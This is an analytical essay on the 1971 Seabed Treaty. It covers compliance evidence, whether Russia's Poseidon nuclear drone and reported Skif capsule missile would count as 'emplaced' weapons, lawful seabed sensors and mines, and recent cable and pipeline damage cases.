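The parties stated in 1983 that none of them had found it necessary to use paragraphs 2 to 5 of Article III, which cover the steps from consultation to referral to the Security Council. They did not mention paragraph 1, which gives the right to observe. Navies probably watch one another's seabed activities often, but they have no duty to report it. A private consultation could also have taken place since 1983 without becoming public, because a state with doubts about another's activities has to notify the other parties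 only if the talks fail.

The absence of complaints is useful evidence of compliance only if somebody would have noticed a violation and spoken up. Suppose an analyst in 1983 initially thought there was a 5% chance that a party had hidden a nuclear weapon on the seabed. If other countries had a 90% chance of detecting it and complaining, eleven years of silence should have lowered the analyst's estimate to about 0.5%. If they had a 10% chance, the estimate should have fallen only to about 4.5%.

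The chance of detection depended on the weapon and the place. If the American intelligence estimate of 1968 was right, the lack of reported violations is good evidence against a large deployment in the open ocean, weaker evidence against one in enclosed seas, and almost no evidence against a few unattended mines. A navy that found a violation might also have kept quiet to avoid revealing how.

The parties' motives are better evidence of compliance than the lack of complaints. Both superpowers already had missile submarines, so a secret site on the seabed would have brought them little military benefit and a serious scandal if discovered. The parties have therefore probably complied, but mostly because they had no good reason to cheat.

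### Drones and commercial surveys

Sweden was right that underwater vehicles would improve. By 2026 a government without a deep-sea navy can hire a company whose drones work at 6,000 metres, twice the depth of the imaginary cylinder. Argentina hired a private firm, Ocean Infinity, after its submarine *San Juan* sank in November 2017 and an international naval search failed to find it. The firm located the wreck a year later at a depth of about 900 metres, under a contract that paid it only if it succeeded. A small country with a particular suspicion could likewise hire a company instead of asking a great power for help.

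Searching without a good idea of where to look is still very hard. In 2018 the same company searched more than 112,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in a little over three months and did not find the aircraft. At that rate, surveying the whole ocean floor would take more than 800 years. Seabed 2030, an international mapping project, reported in June 2025 that modern maps covered just over a quarter of the ocean floor. In deep water, a square 400 metres across can count as mapped with a single depth reading, so a bus-sized cylinder would not show up.

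Civilian work makes the accidental discovery of a weapon on the seabed more likely. Firms survey routes for cables and pipelines, and mining companies photograph large areas of the deep Pacific. Satellites can also detect a ship that stays over one spot for days, as it might while installing something heavy. But the companies' clients own much of the survey data and may keep it private, and a crew looking for metal nodules may not recognise a weapon.

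Even a drone beside the cylinder could not easily detect what was inside. Seawater absorbs most of the radiation from a warhead within a few metres, and a thick steel case would block more. Touching or moving the cylinder could count as interference. Coastal states may also object. Some, including China and India, oppose foreign military surveys within 200 miles of their shores, even where the Seabed Treaty gives a right to observe.

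A state that wants to cheat can also use the same machines to place or service equipment on the seabed without a large ship overhead. In 1969 American officials could argue that the installation work would expose a violator. That argument still holds for a field of missile silos, but it is now weaker for anything small enough for a drone to carry.

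## Russia's Poseidon and the meaning of emplacement

Poseidon is a Russian underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead and runs on a small nuclear reactor. It travels like a submarine, which the Seabed Treaty allows, but a Russian analyst has suggested that it could also stay in one spot and wait for the order to attack. It is unclear whether the treaty allows that.

### From a television leak to sea trials

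Poseidon became public in November 2015, when two Russian television channels showed a chart of it in their coverage of a defence meeting. The Strategist's *Russian nuclear torpedoes* (2015) describes the chart, which labelled the weapon "Status-6". The weapon was to explode near an enemy coast and contaminate the area so heavily that nobody could use it for a long time.

President Vladimir Putin officially announced the drone in March 2018, along with several other new strategic weapons. On 29 October 2025 he said that Russia had tested it the day before. He said that a submarine had released the drone, which had then started its reactor and run on nuclear power for a time.

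Two submarines are meant to carry Poseidon. Russia launched the *Belgorod* in April 2019. It is 184 metres long and reportedly has room for six of the drones (Shaikh, *Russia Launches New Nuclear Submarine*, 2019). The other, the *Khabarovsk*, is the first that Russia designed for the purpose. Lrytas' *Rusija atlieka naujo povandeninio laivo, skirto leisti branduolinius dronus, bandymus* (2026) dates the design contract to 2012 and the start of construction to 2014. The submarine left the building hall in November 2025 and first went to sea on 17 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea that were also reported in Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). Russia's defence ministry calls it a missile cruiser, a term it usually applies to submarines with ballistic missiles, but The War Zone's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched*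 found no indication that it will carry any.

Poseidon does not appear to be in service yet. In July 2026 Putin said that Russia was working to finish it and put it on combat duty. At the end of October Vladimir Maltsev, the head of a Russian naval support group, said that the submarine *Khabarovsk* would soon join the fleet, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). But experts quoted by the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* expected delivery of the submarine in a year or two and the first Poseidon patrols before 2030, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

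Earlier announcements are a reason to prefer the later dates. In January 2023 the Russian news agency TASS reported that the first batch of Poseidons was ready for the *Belgorod*, almost three years before the reactor test that Putin described.

### Speed, range and yield

Putin has made large claims for Poseidon but given few numbers. In 2018 he said it could cross oceans at great depth and move several times faster than a submarine, and in 2025 he said it was more powerful than Russia's new Sarmat missile. The *Izvestia* report describes a drone about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, with a speed of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 km/h). *Nuclear Torpedo Drones and Their Legality in War* (Pedrozo, 2023) gives a reported speed of 70 to 100 knots and a depth of about 3,300 feet (1,000 metres).

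Estimates of the warhead's yield differ far more. Pedrozo puts it at up to 100 megatons, twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, while Naval News' *Russian Navy’s Kharabovsk Special Purpose Submarine Hits the Water* puts it at up to two megatons. Both figures had circulated in the Russian press before Western writers used them, so neither is really independent. No foreign government has published measurements of a Poseidon at sea.

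The claimed range is more believable than the highest claimed speeds. A reactor can give a drone almost unlimited range, as it does for submarines, although nobody outside Russia knows whether this one can run for weeks without a crew to repair it. The power a vehicle needs under water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so reaching 100 knots would take almost three times as much power as 70 knots in the same hull. Even at 70 knots, a voyage of 4,000 nautical miles would take more than two days, compared with about half an hour for a ballistic missile.

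It is also doubtful that Poseidon could flood a coast with a giant wave. An earthquake causes a tsunami by moving a long stretch of ocean floor at once, whereas an explosion pushes water away from a single point. The resulting waves are shorter, lose height quickly and tend to break in shallow water before they reach land. Radioactive contamination is a more credible threat. An explosion near the bottom of a harbour would throw up irradiated water and mud, and even two megatons would be enough to destroy a port city.

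The Seabed Treaty's ban covers nuclear weapons of any yield, but Poseidon's ability to move under its own power matters a great deal in applying it.

### Ships, crawlers and mines

Article I, as printed by NTI, forbids parties to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons on the seabed, or facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". The article does not mention vehicles.

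The American delegate, James Leonard, did mention submarines when presenting the joint draft in Geneva on 7 October 1969. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969) shows that he wanted submarines, and all other vehicles that can navigate in the water above the seabed, to be viewed "in the same way as any other ships". A submarine would therefore not violate the treaty by anchoring to the seabed or resting on it. But in the same speech Leonard said that the treaty would ban nuclear mines anchored to the seabed or placed on it.

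On this view, a nuclear mine lying on the ocean floor would be illegal, but a missile submarine resting beside it would not, because the submarine is a ship that can move away under its own power.

Later that month the British delegate, Lord Chalfont, asked about "creepy-crawlies", nuclear-armed machines that could move only in contact with the seabed. The Americans answered that the treaty banned them. Hansard (1977), the record of the British Parliament, shows that a member asked whether Britain would press the Soviet Union to accept this view publicly. The government replied that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had challenged it.

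Leonard's speech is not part of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in light of the treaty's purpose. It could use the negotiating record to confirm that meaning or settle an ambiguity. "Emplace" is ambiguous when applied to a machine that can move away under its own power, so a court would give the speech some weight. It would give it more because Leonard spoke for one of the two governments that wrote the draft, and because the two had dealt with submarines in their private negotiations.

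In his speech, Leonard treated submarines and other vehicles as ships, but mentioned only submarines when explaining that a vessel could rest on the bottom. His reasoning seems to apply to other vehicles too, since a submarine may rest there because it is a ship. But Leonard was probably thinking of vessels with crews, and nobody at the conference discussed an uncrewed machine that would destroy itself in carrying out its task.

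American officials had seen that vehicles of this kind would be difficult to regulate. Their first draft of the treaty banned only fixed weapons. According to their instructions of May 1969, in Foreign Relations of the United States, this would keep open the option of mobile weapons. It would also spare observers having to find and identify equipment that could work either on the seabed or in the water above it. The final treaty dropped the word "fixed" but did not explain what to do about such equipment.

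### Poseidon in five situations

A Poseidon crossing the ocean does not break the Seabed Treaty, however close to the bottom it travels. The Strategist reached the same conclusion in 2015, but said an expansive reading might cover the drone because it is designed to explode against the coast and the seabed, whereas an ordinary torpedo explodes against a ship. That argument is weak because Article I covers where a state puts a weapon before using it, and many other nuclear weapons could also explode on the seabed.

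The hardest case is a Poseidon that settles on the ocean floor 300 miles from New York and stays there for three weeks. Russia could cite the American statement of 1969 in its defense. If a craft that can navigate above the seabed counts as a ship, it may rest on the bottom, and the treaty sets no limit on how long. The United States could answer that Poseidon is itself a weapon rather than a ship carrying one. A torpedo can navigate too, but few people would call it a ship. On this view, a state that orders a Poseidon to lie on the seabed has placed a nuclear weapon there.

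Russia would probably have the better argument as long as the drone arrived under its own power and could leave the same way. Its case would be much weaker if a surface ship had lowered the drone to the bottom with its reactor shut down, or if another vessel had to release it. The drone would then be little different from a mine. A Poseidon that sank after a breakdown would not count as emplaced, because emplacing something is a deliberate act. Russia could also use a breakdown as an excuse if another country found a Poseidon on the seabed.

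Storing a Poseidon in a container on the deep seabed would be illegal. The container does not navigate, so the argument about ships does not apply. If Russia designed it specifically for nuclear-armed Poseidons, it would break the treaty even when empty. Russia might say that the container could hold any large drone, including unarmed ones. Leonard rejected a similar excuse in 1969, saying that a facility specifically designed for nuclear weapons was not exempt because it could also use conventional ones. A truly general-purpose container would be lawful when empty, but putting a nuclear-armed drone in it would still place a nuclear weapon on the seabed.

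A fixed dock that held Poseidons and released them on command would be the clearest violation, because Article I names "launching installations". A station that recharged research drones would be lawful, even if its owner could later adapt it for Poseidons. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to look for features that only a Poseidon needed, such as a cradle of the right size, equipment for handling a reactor, or a secure link for launch orders.

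If Russia built the same dock within 12 miles of its own coast, the treaty would allow it. Article I exempts a coastal state in this belt, and other parties have the right to observe only beyond it. But if the dock held nuclear-armed Poseidons, it would go against the non-binding statement of 1989, in which all the parties, including the Soviet Union, said they had no intention of putting nuclear weapons on the seabed in this belt.

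The exempt area may be wider than 12 miles in places, because the treaty did not settle the Soviet claim that the whole White Sea is internal waters. If that claim is valid, Russia could legally build a dock in the middle of the White Sea, where the *Khabarovsk* held its trials. A dock there would be close to the shipyard and easy to guard. Given Poseidon's range, Russia would gain little by putting a dock in international waters, where it would be illegal and foreign navies could reach it.

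North Korea could do any of these things without breaking the Seabed Treaty, because it has not joined. In July 2023 it paraded a drone that Pedrozo says is probably from its Haeil class. The drone is about 52 feet (16 metres) long and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. It probably runs on diesel and batteries, with an estimated range of 540 nautical miles at an average of 4.6 knots, so its longest voyage would take about five days. Because it is so slow, placing it near its target in advance would be more useful than doing the same with Poseidon.

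### Skif, the reported missile in a capsule

Russia may also be working on a ballistic missile called Skif ("Scythian") that would wait on the ocean floor. According to the Russian website www1.ru (2025), a submarine would drop the missile in a sealed container, which would lie on the seabed for up to several months. When the container received a signal, it would turn upright and the missile would launch.

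The evidence for Skif is thin. The description on www1.ru comes from a commentator, Sergei Marzhetsky, who presents Skif as an answer to American missile defences, and the accompanying photograph shows an older submarine-launched missile, the R-29RM. In May 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported that experts thought a Russian vessel, the *Zvezdochka*, might be involved in the programme, but observers had previously linked it to Poseidon, so its movements could have another explanation. RBC-Ukraine also cites a German expert, Helge Adrians, who warns that such missiles would be very hard to find or destroy, but his warning is about the concept and does not show that Russia has built one.

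The idea is feasible. In the 1960s the American company General Dynamics developed a similar capsule, Orca, which would have floated to the surface when it received a sonar signal, then fired its missile. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States tested it successfully but gave it up. Adrians thinks the main attraction is low cost, since a capsule needs no crew, fuel or submarine of its own. But the owner would still have to send it orders through seawater and retrieve it for maintenance.

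If the descriptions are accurate, Skif would be much easier to judge than Poseidon, because its capsule lies where a submarine dropped it and cannot navigate. A nuclear-armed Skif on the deep seabed would therefore plainly be an emplaced weapon. Russia could not defend it by arguing that the missile leaves the seabed before it fires, because placing it there would already be a violation. Nor could Russia argue that a submarine had delivered it, since a ship may carry nuclear weapons but may not lay them on the seabed.

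The ban would not cover the missile itself if it carried a conventional warhead, but the capsule would still be illegal if Russia had designed it specifically for nuclear missiles. Russia could also keep nuclear-armed Skifs in its own coastal waters without breaking the Seabed Treaty. In a crisis, it could withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice and move them further out.

The reports are therefore a reason to watch for Skif, but they are far too weak to support an accusation. Poseidon is a real programme with two large submarines and an announced test, while the evidence for Skif is little more than commentators' claims.

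### Literal and purpose-based readings

The dispute over a Poseidon waiting on the seabed is about whether Article I should depend on the type of machine or its use. On a literal reading, a machine that can navigate is a vehicle that has stopped, not an object that somebody has emplaced. A purpose-based reading considers whether a state is using the seabed to keep a nuclear weapon ready, and by that standard a Poseidon on standby serves the same purpose as a mine.

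The purpose-based reading prevents an evasion. If any ability to move through water exempted a weapon from the ban, a state could fit a motor to a nuclear mine and leave it off a foreign coast for a year. The treaty's title and preamble show that the parties wanted to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, and a country with a warhead lying near its harbour would feel no safer because the warhead could move. The removal of "fixed" from the draft also supports this reading, since it suggests that mobility alone does not exempt a weapon.

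But the parties did not agree to keep the ocean free of waiting nuclear weapons. Both superpowers relied on submarines whose task was to hide and wait, and neither would have signed a treaty that restricted them. A rule against using the seabed to keep a weapon ready would also cover a missile submarine resting on the bottom, which Leonard had said was lawful. The preamble calls the treaty only "a step towards" removing the seabed from the arms race. Reading it as complete removal would give the non-nuclear states something they asked for in 1969 and did not get.

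A literal rule is also easier to apply, because observers can see whether a machine has a propeller and rudders but can only guess at its orders. The United States has its own reason to be careful about arguing that an uncrewed vehicle loses the status of a ship when it rests on the bottom. It is developing large underwater drones, and others could use the argument against those drones in other disputes, such as those over navigation rights.

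A sensible position between the two is that a machine should count as a vehicle only if it can really navigate and is doing so, since the American statement protects vehicles because they can navigate. A drone that comes and goes on patrol, as a submarine does, would qualify, but a motorised mine that stays in one place until it attacks would not, because its motor only carries the warhead over the last few miles. This test follows the negotiating record more closely than a general appeal to purpose does. It would still allow a Poseidon to rest for three weeks and then move on.

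The parties could settle the matter by amending the treaty, but the amendment would probably not bind Russia. The joint draft of October 1969 gave every nuclear-armed party a veto over amendments. Under the final text, an amendment needs the support of only a majority of the parties, but it applies only to those that accept it. A majority could therefore define a resting drone as an emplaced weapon, but Russia could reject the amendment and continue as before. An interpretation agreed at a review conference would also need Russia's agreement to bind it.

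### How a breach could be discovered

Other countries would be most likely to notice a dock. Building one in deep water would take heavy equipment, many voyages and probably a cable, and submarines would have to keep visiting it. FAS recounts the American argument of 1969 that such structures are too large to hide. That argument still holds fairly well for a dock, but a container 20 metres long could be lowered to the seabed in a single night, and a Poseidon needs no structure.

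The carrier submarines are the most useful things to watch. There are only two, and both are very large. Commercial satellites photographed the *Khabarovsk* within days of its launch, clearly enough for an analyst to measure it at 135 to 140 metres. Foreign navies can follow such a submarine from port or listen for it at sea. If it returned lighter or with empty launch tubes, it might have left something behind, although outsiders would find this hard to establish.

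At 60 knots or more, Poseidon's propulsion and the water rushing past it would make a lot of noise, which listening arrays might pick up from far away. At low speed it would be much quieter. The Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov, quoted in *Izvestia*, argued that a motionless Poseidon would be hard to find for this reason. He spoke only of it waiting somewhere in the ocean, not necessarily on the bottom, and no Russian official is known to have announced such a plan.

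A navy that found a Poseidon on the seabed would have trouble proving a violation. Photographs could show its size and shape but not its warhead. A radiation detector held against the hull would not prove that it carried a nuclear warhead either, because the drone's reactor also gives off radiation. The 2015 chart described a "multipurpose" system, so Russia could say that this one carried only sensors. To show that the drone had been there for weeks rather than hours, the navy would have to keep watching it or come back repeatedly.

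Russia could also easily answer a complaint under Article III by ordering the drone to move away. This would remove the disputed object and demonstrate that it was a vehicle. A container or a Skif capsule could not move away, and a photograph of one with recognisable missile equipment would be strong evidence by itself.

### Other treaties that might limit these weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It did not limit Poseidon, because it counted only ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Either government could raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission, but the other did not have to accept limits on it. The treaty's end may matter more for Skif. New START allowed deployed launchers for submarine missiles only on submarines, so it would probably have barred Russia from putting such a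 missile in a seabed launcher, even in its own waters.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still forbids Russia to set off nuclear explosions under water. Russia may test Poseidon's reactor and steering at sea but not its warhead, so predictions about the waves and contamination from a detonation will remain calculations. The Antarctic Treaty would give other states grounds to object to a Poseidon waiting south of 60° South, although Russia could cite the high-seas rights that the treaty preserves.

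Pedrozo, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that Poseidon is already unlawful under the law of war. A 1977 convention forbids states to manipulate natural processes as a weapon if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a few months. Pedrozo thinks a radioactive wave would easily qualify. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

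The argument is strong against using Poseidon to flood and contaminate a coast. It is weaker as a claim that the weapon itself is unlawful, because Russian commentators also describe it as a weapon against groups of warships, and an attack far out at sea would not depend on a wave reaching land. Several nuclear powers also dispute that the 1977 addition applies to nuclear weapons at all. These agreements restrict what a state may do in war, but not how many Poseidons Russia builds or where it keeps them, and they give nobody a right to check.

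No treaty in force in December 2026 therefore limits Poseidon as a weapon. Asia Times calls it an emerging test of arms control. A future agreement would probably have to name it or define a category of long-range nuclear drones. Counting the carrier submarines and their launch tubes would be the easiest way to verify a limit, but it would not show where the drones were after they left the tubes.

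## Sensors, mines and cables: military uses of the seabed that stayed lawful

The Seabed Treaty allows conventional military equipment on the ocean floor, which navies have used mainly to listen for submarines. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon there. Comparing what the treaty allows with what it bans is one way to judge whether the ban made a difference.

### SOSUS, the American listening network

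The US Navy's Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, uses microphones on the seabed to find submarines. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of miles in the deep ocean, because changes in temperature and pressure trap it in a layer called the deep sound channel. A submarine's machinery gives off steady tones. Lines of microphones pick these up, and cables carry the signals to stations on shore, where analysts look for the tones on charts. Each line shows roughly which direction a sound comes from, so two lines far apart can locate a submarine.

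The navy built the system quickly. According to the U.S. Navy's *Origins of SOSUS*, the navy arranged with Britain in July 1951 to use a site on Eleuthera in the Bahamas, and engineers laid the first deep-water line there, 1,000 feet (300 metres) long with 40 microphones. In April 1952 a group of admirals watched the equipment track an American submarine and left before the trial ended because they were already convinced. The navy ordered six stations that June. The first began operating in Puerto Rico in November 1954.

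SOSUS was more than fourteen years old when the Soviet Union proposed the full demilitarization of the seabed, and it kept operating afterwards. At its peak in the 1980s, 31 centres processed data from the cables and from ships towing similar equipment, according to Reuters' *U.S. revives Cold War submarine spy program to counter China* (2023). The US government did not make the network public until 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, the US Navy cut the network back, and analysts spent more time on whales and undersea earthquakes.

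Only two centres were left by 2023, but the navy was replacing and extending the cables. It had also paid for a portable sensor called TRAPS, which sits on the seafloor and could be dropped from a fishing boat. Reuters based this account on contracts, ship-tracking data and anonymous sources. The navy confirmed only that it was renewing its systems, and the cables' positions are still secret.

### Mines and dormant payloads

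In 1972, the year the Seabed Treaty came into force, the US Navy awarded the production contract for CAPTOR, a deep-water mine. CAPTOR was a capsule anchored to the ocean floor that held a torpedo with a conventional warhead. It detected submarines by sound, did not respond to surface ships, and released the torpedo when a target came within about 7 kilometres. The navy wanted it mainly to close the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to Soviet submarines if war broke out. CAPTOR was in service from 1979 to 2001. In 1980, government auditors found that the navy needed more of the mines than it planned to buy (*Issues Identified in 21 Recently Published Major Weapon System Reports*, from the GAO).

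CAPTOR was lawful because its warhead was conventional. States regard naval mines as lawful in themselves, according to Arimatsu's workshop summary for Chatham House, a London think tank. A 1907 Hague convention and the general law of war regulate how states use the mines.

The navy is now buying a successor, Hammerhead, which holds a newer torpedo, the MK 54. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes it as a replacement for CAPTOR's capability. In August 2026 the navy ordered 188 more for $229.7 million, or about $1.2 million each including support equipment. The manufacturer should finish the work by October 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*. In December 2024 the Congressional Research Service reported that the navy wanted to lay the mines covertly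 from very large underwater drones, as quoted in Ocean News' *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining*. The contracts don't show whether the navy has laid any.

In January 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Upward Falling Payloads, a programme to study containers that could hold many kinds of equipment, such as surveillance drones (DARPA, 2013). The containers would lie on the deep-ocean floor for years until a remote signal activated them, then float up and release their contents. The navy would not have to send a ship across an ocean in a crisis.

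*U.S. to Test Seabed Resupply Systems by 2016* (2014), a Military.com article, reports that DARPA paid for more than ten studies in the first phase and mentions weapons as a possible cargo. But DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads Advances Deep-Sea Payload Technology* (2014) calls the systems "nonlethal", a stricter limit than the Seabed Treaty required. The public accounts describe research and planned tests, not a system in service.

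### China's sensor networks

Outsiders have examined the Blue Ocean Information Network more closely than any other Chinese system. The state-owned company CETC built it between Hainan and the Paracel Islands from 2016 to 2019. *Exploring China's Unmanned Ocean Network*, by AMTI, a maritime research project at CSIS, used satellite images to confirm five floating platforms and one fixed to a reef as of June 2020. These carry radar and communications equipment above the water. A Chinese journal article also showed underwater sonar arrays, including a fixed one running out from Woody Island, but AMTI could not verify them. The article may have described a plan, since it also showed a platform on another reef where satellite images showed none.

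Chinese media have written about an "Underwater Great Wall" in the South China Sea. Sutton, in *Good Wind ears*, cites reports that it will have sensors as deep as 2,000 metres and cost 2 billion yuan ($313 million). Further out, the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in 2018 that it was operating one sensor in the Mariana Trench and another near the island of Yap. China says these two sensors are for science. American naval sources told Reuters that the sensors could also detect submarines near the US base on Guam.

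The effort has since spread much further. Chinese government and university records show that China has deployed hundreds of sensors, buoys and underwater arrays, including one set around India and Sri Lanka, according to the Reuters investigation *China charts ocean floor for potential US submarine conflict* (Baird Maritime, March 2026). Many of the instruments measure temperature, salinity and currents. Climate scientists need these data, which also help navies predict how sound will travel. *China's secret underwater surveillance system* (Alsaker, May 2026) reported that an Indonesian fisherman had pulled up a device linked to the network.

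These instruments are as hard to classify as the satellite antennas in Antarctica, but the classification matters less because even a purely military sensor is lawful on the seabed.

Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, the head of US naval intelligence, has warned that surveys for deep-sea mining could help China decide where to put "pre-positioned weapons platforms" (Brookes 2026, *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*). He does not report that China has put any weapon on the seabed.

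### Seabed warfare since 2022

Several governments now treat the ocean floor as a place where they may have to fight. France published a seabed warfare strategy in February 2022 that aimed to send drones and robots down to 6,000 metres. Britain bought a commercial vessel in early 2023 and turned it into *Proteus*, a naval ship that carries underwater vehicles and helps protect cables. NATO created a unit to coordinate protection of cables and pipelines in February 2023 and began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry in January 2025. These governments describe the programmes as defensive, but a robot that can inspect a cable at 6,000 metres could also carry a tool to cut one.

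In the spring of 2026, Russia's secretive directorate for deep-sea work, GUGI, rehearsed using a new device for disabling cables near Svalbard, according to two unnamed Western officials quoted in *NATO Allies Foil Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026). The officials said that British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the Russian vessels, which left without finishing the exercise. Two cables in the area, which lie as deep as 2,700 metres, carry data from the SvalSat ground station to mainland Norway.

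Britain and Norway had announced in April that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in the Arctic, but the claim that the device exists comes from the two officials. The Kremlin denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries.

### Who damaged the cables and pipelines

A broken cable is weak evidence of an attack. About 200 cuts happen worldwide each year, according to Brookes (2026), in *Rear Admiral Mike Brookes Question for the Record Response*, and fishing gear and anchors cause most of them. The best-known cases since 2022 differ a good deal in what investigators have established:

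| Date | What was damaged | What is known about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2022** | Nord Stream gas pipelines, Baltic Sea | Explosives, so certainly deliberate. German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians; Ukraine's government denies involvement |
| **February 2023** | Two cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands | Taiwan suspected two Chinese vessels but gave no direct evidence |
| **October 2023** | Balticconnector gas pipeline, Finland to Estonia | The anchor of a Chinese-owned ship, *Newnew Polar Bear*. A Chinese investigation called it an accident in a storm |
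| **November 2024** | Two data cables in the Baltic | The anchor of a Chinese ship, *Yi Peng 3*. Swedish investigators could not establish whether the crew acted on purpose |
| **December 2024** | Estlink 2 power cable and several data cables, Gulf of Finland | The anchor of a tanker carrying Russian oil, *Eagle S*. Finland charged three officers |
| **February 2025** | Cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands | A Taiwanese court convicted the Chinese captain of *Hong Tai 58* of cutting it deliberately |

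In most of the anchor cases, investigators identified the ship but not the motive. A crew may fail to notice a dragging anchor in bad weather, and a government that wanted to cut a cable and deny it would choose a method that looks like such an accident. Several cases in one small sea make coincidence less likely, but they do not show who gave an order, if anyone did. Even the verdict in Taiwan concerned the captain and did not establish that the Chinese government was behind the act.

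Prosecuting the crews has also been difficult. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the *Eagle S* case, finding that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage had happened outside its territorial waters. Prosecutors appealed.

The Seabed Treaty does not cover any of these cases, because neither an anchor nor a conventional explosive is a weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet draft of 1969 would probably have covered a device that a navy left on the seabed to cut cables, but it would not have covered a merchant ship's anchor.

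### Whether the ban made the difference

At first sight, the comparison suggests that the treaty worked. Navies used the seabed in the ways it allowed and did not place the weapons it banned there. Practical difficulties alone do not explain this, since the US Navy bought CAPTOR, a mine designed to wait under water for weeks or months. It also had nuclear torpedoes and nuclear depth charges in the 1970s, so a nuclear version of the mine was at least conceivable.

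But most of what navies have put on the deep seabed is sensors. The CAPTORs were for use in war, and no standing CAPTOR minefield is publicly known. DARPA kept weapons out of its containers, although the law allowed conventional weapons. Conventional weapons therefore seem to have stayed mostly off the deep seabed in peacetime without a treaty banning them, which makes the absence of nuclear weapons less impressive.

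Sensors and nuclear weapons also differ too much for a fair comparison. A microphone on the seabed can listen from the same spot for years without a crew, which a submarine cannot do. Submarines are already a better place for nuclear missiles than the seabed. Losing a warhead to an enemy would be a disaster, unlike losing a microphone. And a nuclear CAPTOR mine would have had to set off a nuclear explosion without a human decision, which governments had good reason to avoid even without the treaty.

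No state is known to have placed nuclear weapons on the seabed when or where the ban did not apply. Before 1972 no treaty prohibited it, and the United States had been installing equipment there for two decades. Since then, parties have remained free to place nuclear weapons on the seabed off their own coasts, and the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty have been free to do so in the deep ocean too.

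Each of these comparisons has a weakness. Deep-sea engineering was still at an early stage in the 1960s, and the non-members had small arsenals. A weapon allowed only in coastal waters may not be worth developing, so the ban further out could also have helped keep such weapons out of the coastal belt. Still, the results are consistent, and low military value probably explains most of the restraint. The treaty may have strengthened that restraint by easing each superpower's fear of the other's plans.

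### Records that could settle the question

The best evidence of the treaty's influence would be a record of officials dropping a seabed nuclear weapon because it was illegal, even though a navy wanted it and engineers thought it would work. If officials rejected a project because of its cost before any lawyer saw it, that would suggest the treaty was not the reason.

The American papers of 1969 contain no such case. The closest is the Joint Chiefs' crawling launcher, which was only an option, not a project that anyone had to cancel.

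Decisions made after 1972 would be more informative. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Pentagon compared dozens of ways to base its new MX missile, some of them at sea. Those studies are a good place to look for a seabed scheme and the reasons against it. Soviet records matter just as much, but most are closed to researchers. Until historians have examined both, it remains uncertain whether the law ever stopped a government from building a weapon.

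If Russia deployed the reported Skif missile on the seabed only in its own coastal waters, that would suggest that the ban restrains it, although Russia might also choose those waters because they are the easiest to guard.

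## Why states accepted both bans: low value, clear borders or inspection

States may have accepted the two bans because weapons in Antarctica and on the seabed had little military value. Clear borders may have made the agreements easy to write and breaches easy to recognise, or inspection may have given governments the confidence to sign. Each ban may also have served another bargain, such as the truce over Antarctic claims. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about which bans states will accept.

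### Low value and clear borders

The seabed talks are a good test of whether low military value made a ban acceptable, because the same governments considered banning several kinds of equipment from the same ocean floor. The United States agreed to give up nuclear weapons on the seabed, which it had no plans to build, but kept the listening arrays it used every day. A clear border cannot explain the difference, since the same border would have applied to both.

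Governments could give up these weapons because they were worth little, but they had a reason to negotiate bans only because they were unsure of each other and thought the weapons plausible enough to fear. Dulles, for example, was unsure about Soviet plans for Antarctica.

The evidence for clear borders is weaker. A clear border helps negotiators write a ban but gives governments little reason to want one. Antarctica's line at 60° South is simple, but the superpowers signed the Seabed Treaty without agreeing whether it covered the White Sea. The Arctic has no such treaty, although a simple line is available there too. Shepherd and Hettema (2025), in *Demilitarising the Arctic Ocean*, named their plan after the 66th parallel.

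### Other bargains

In Antarctica, states also agreed to freeze territorial claims, which claimant states accepted only together with a ban on foreign bases. According to *Pax Antarctica*, the freeze let the parties gain without losing what they thought important, and the agreement also reduced their costs.

The Seabed Treaty contains no such truce, and Article IV leaves maritime claims as they were, but the treaty was useful to the superpowers in another way. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used Cold War arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Cameron is writing about arms control in general, but the American papers on the seabed fit the argument, since officials wanted to keep the subject away from a larger United Nations committee. This explains why the superpowers wanted a treaty at all, but military value better explains why they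 banned nuclear weapons and left out other equipment.

### Coe and Vaynman on openness and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its weapons. But inspection may reveal too much, since inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

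An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. It must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both, the states cannot agree.

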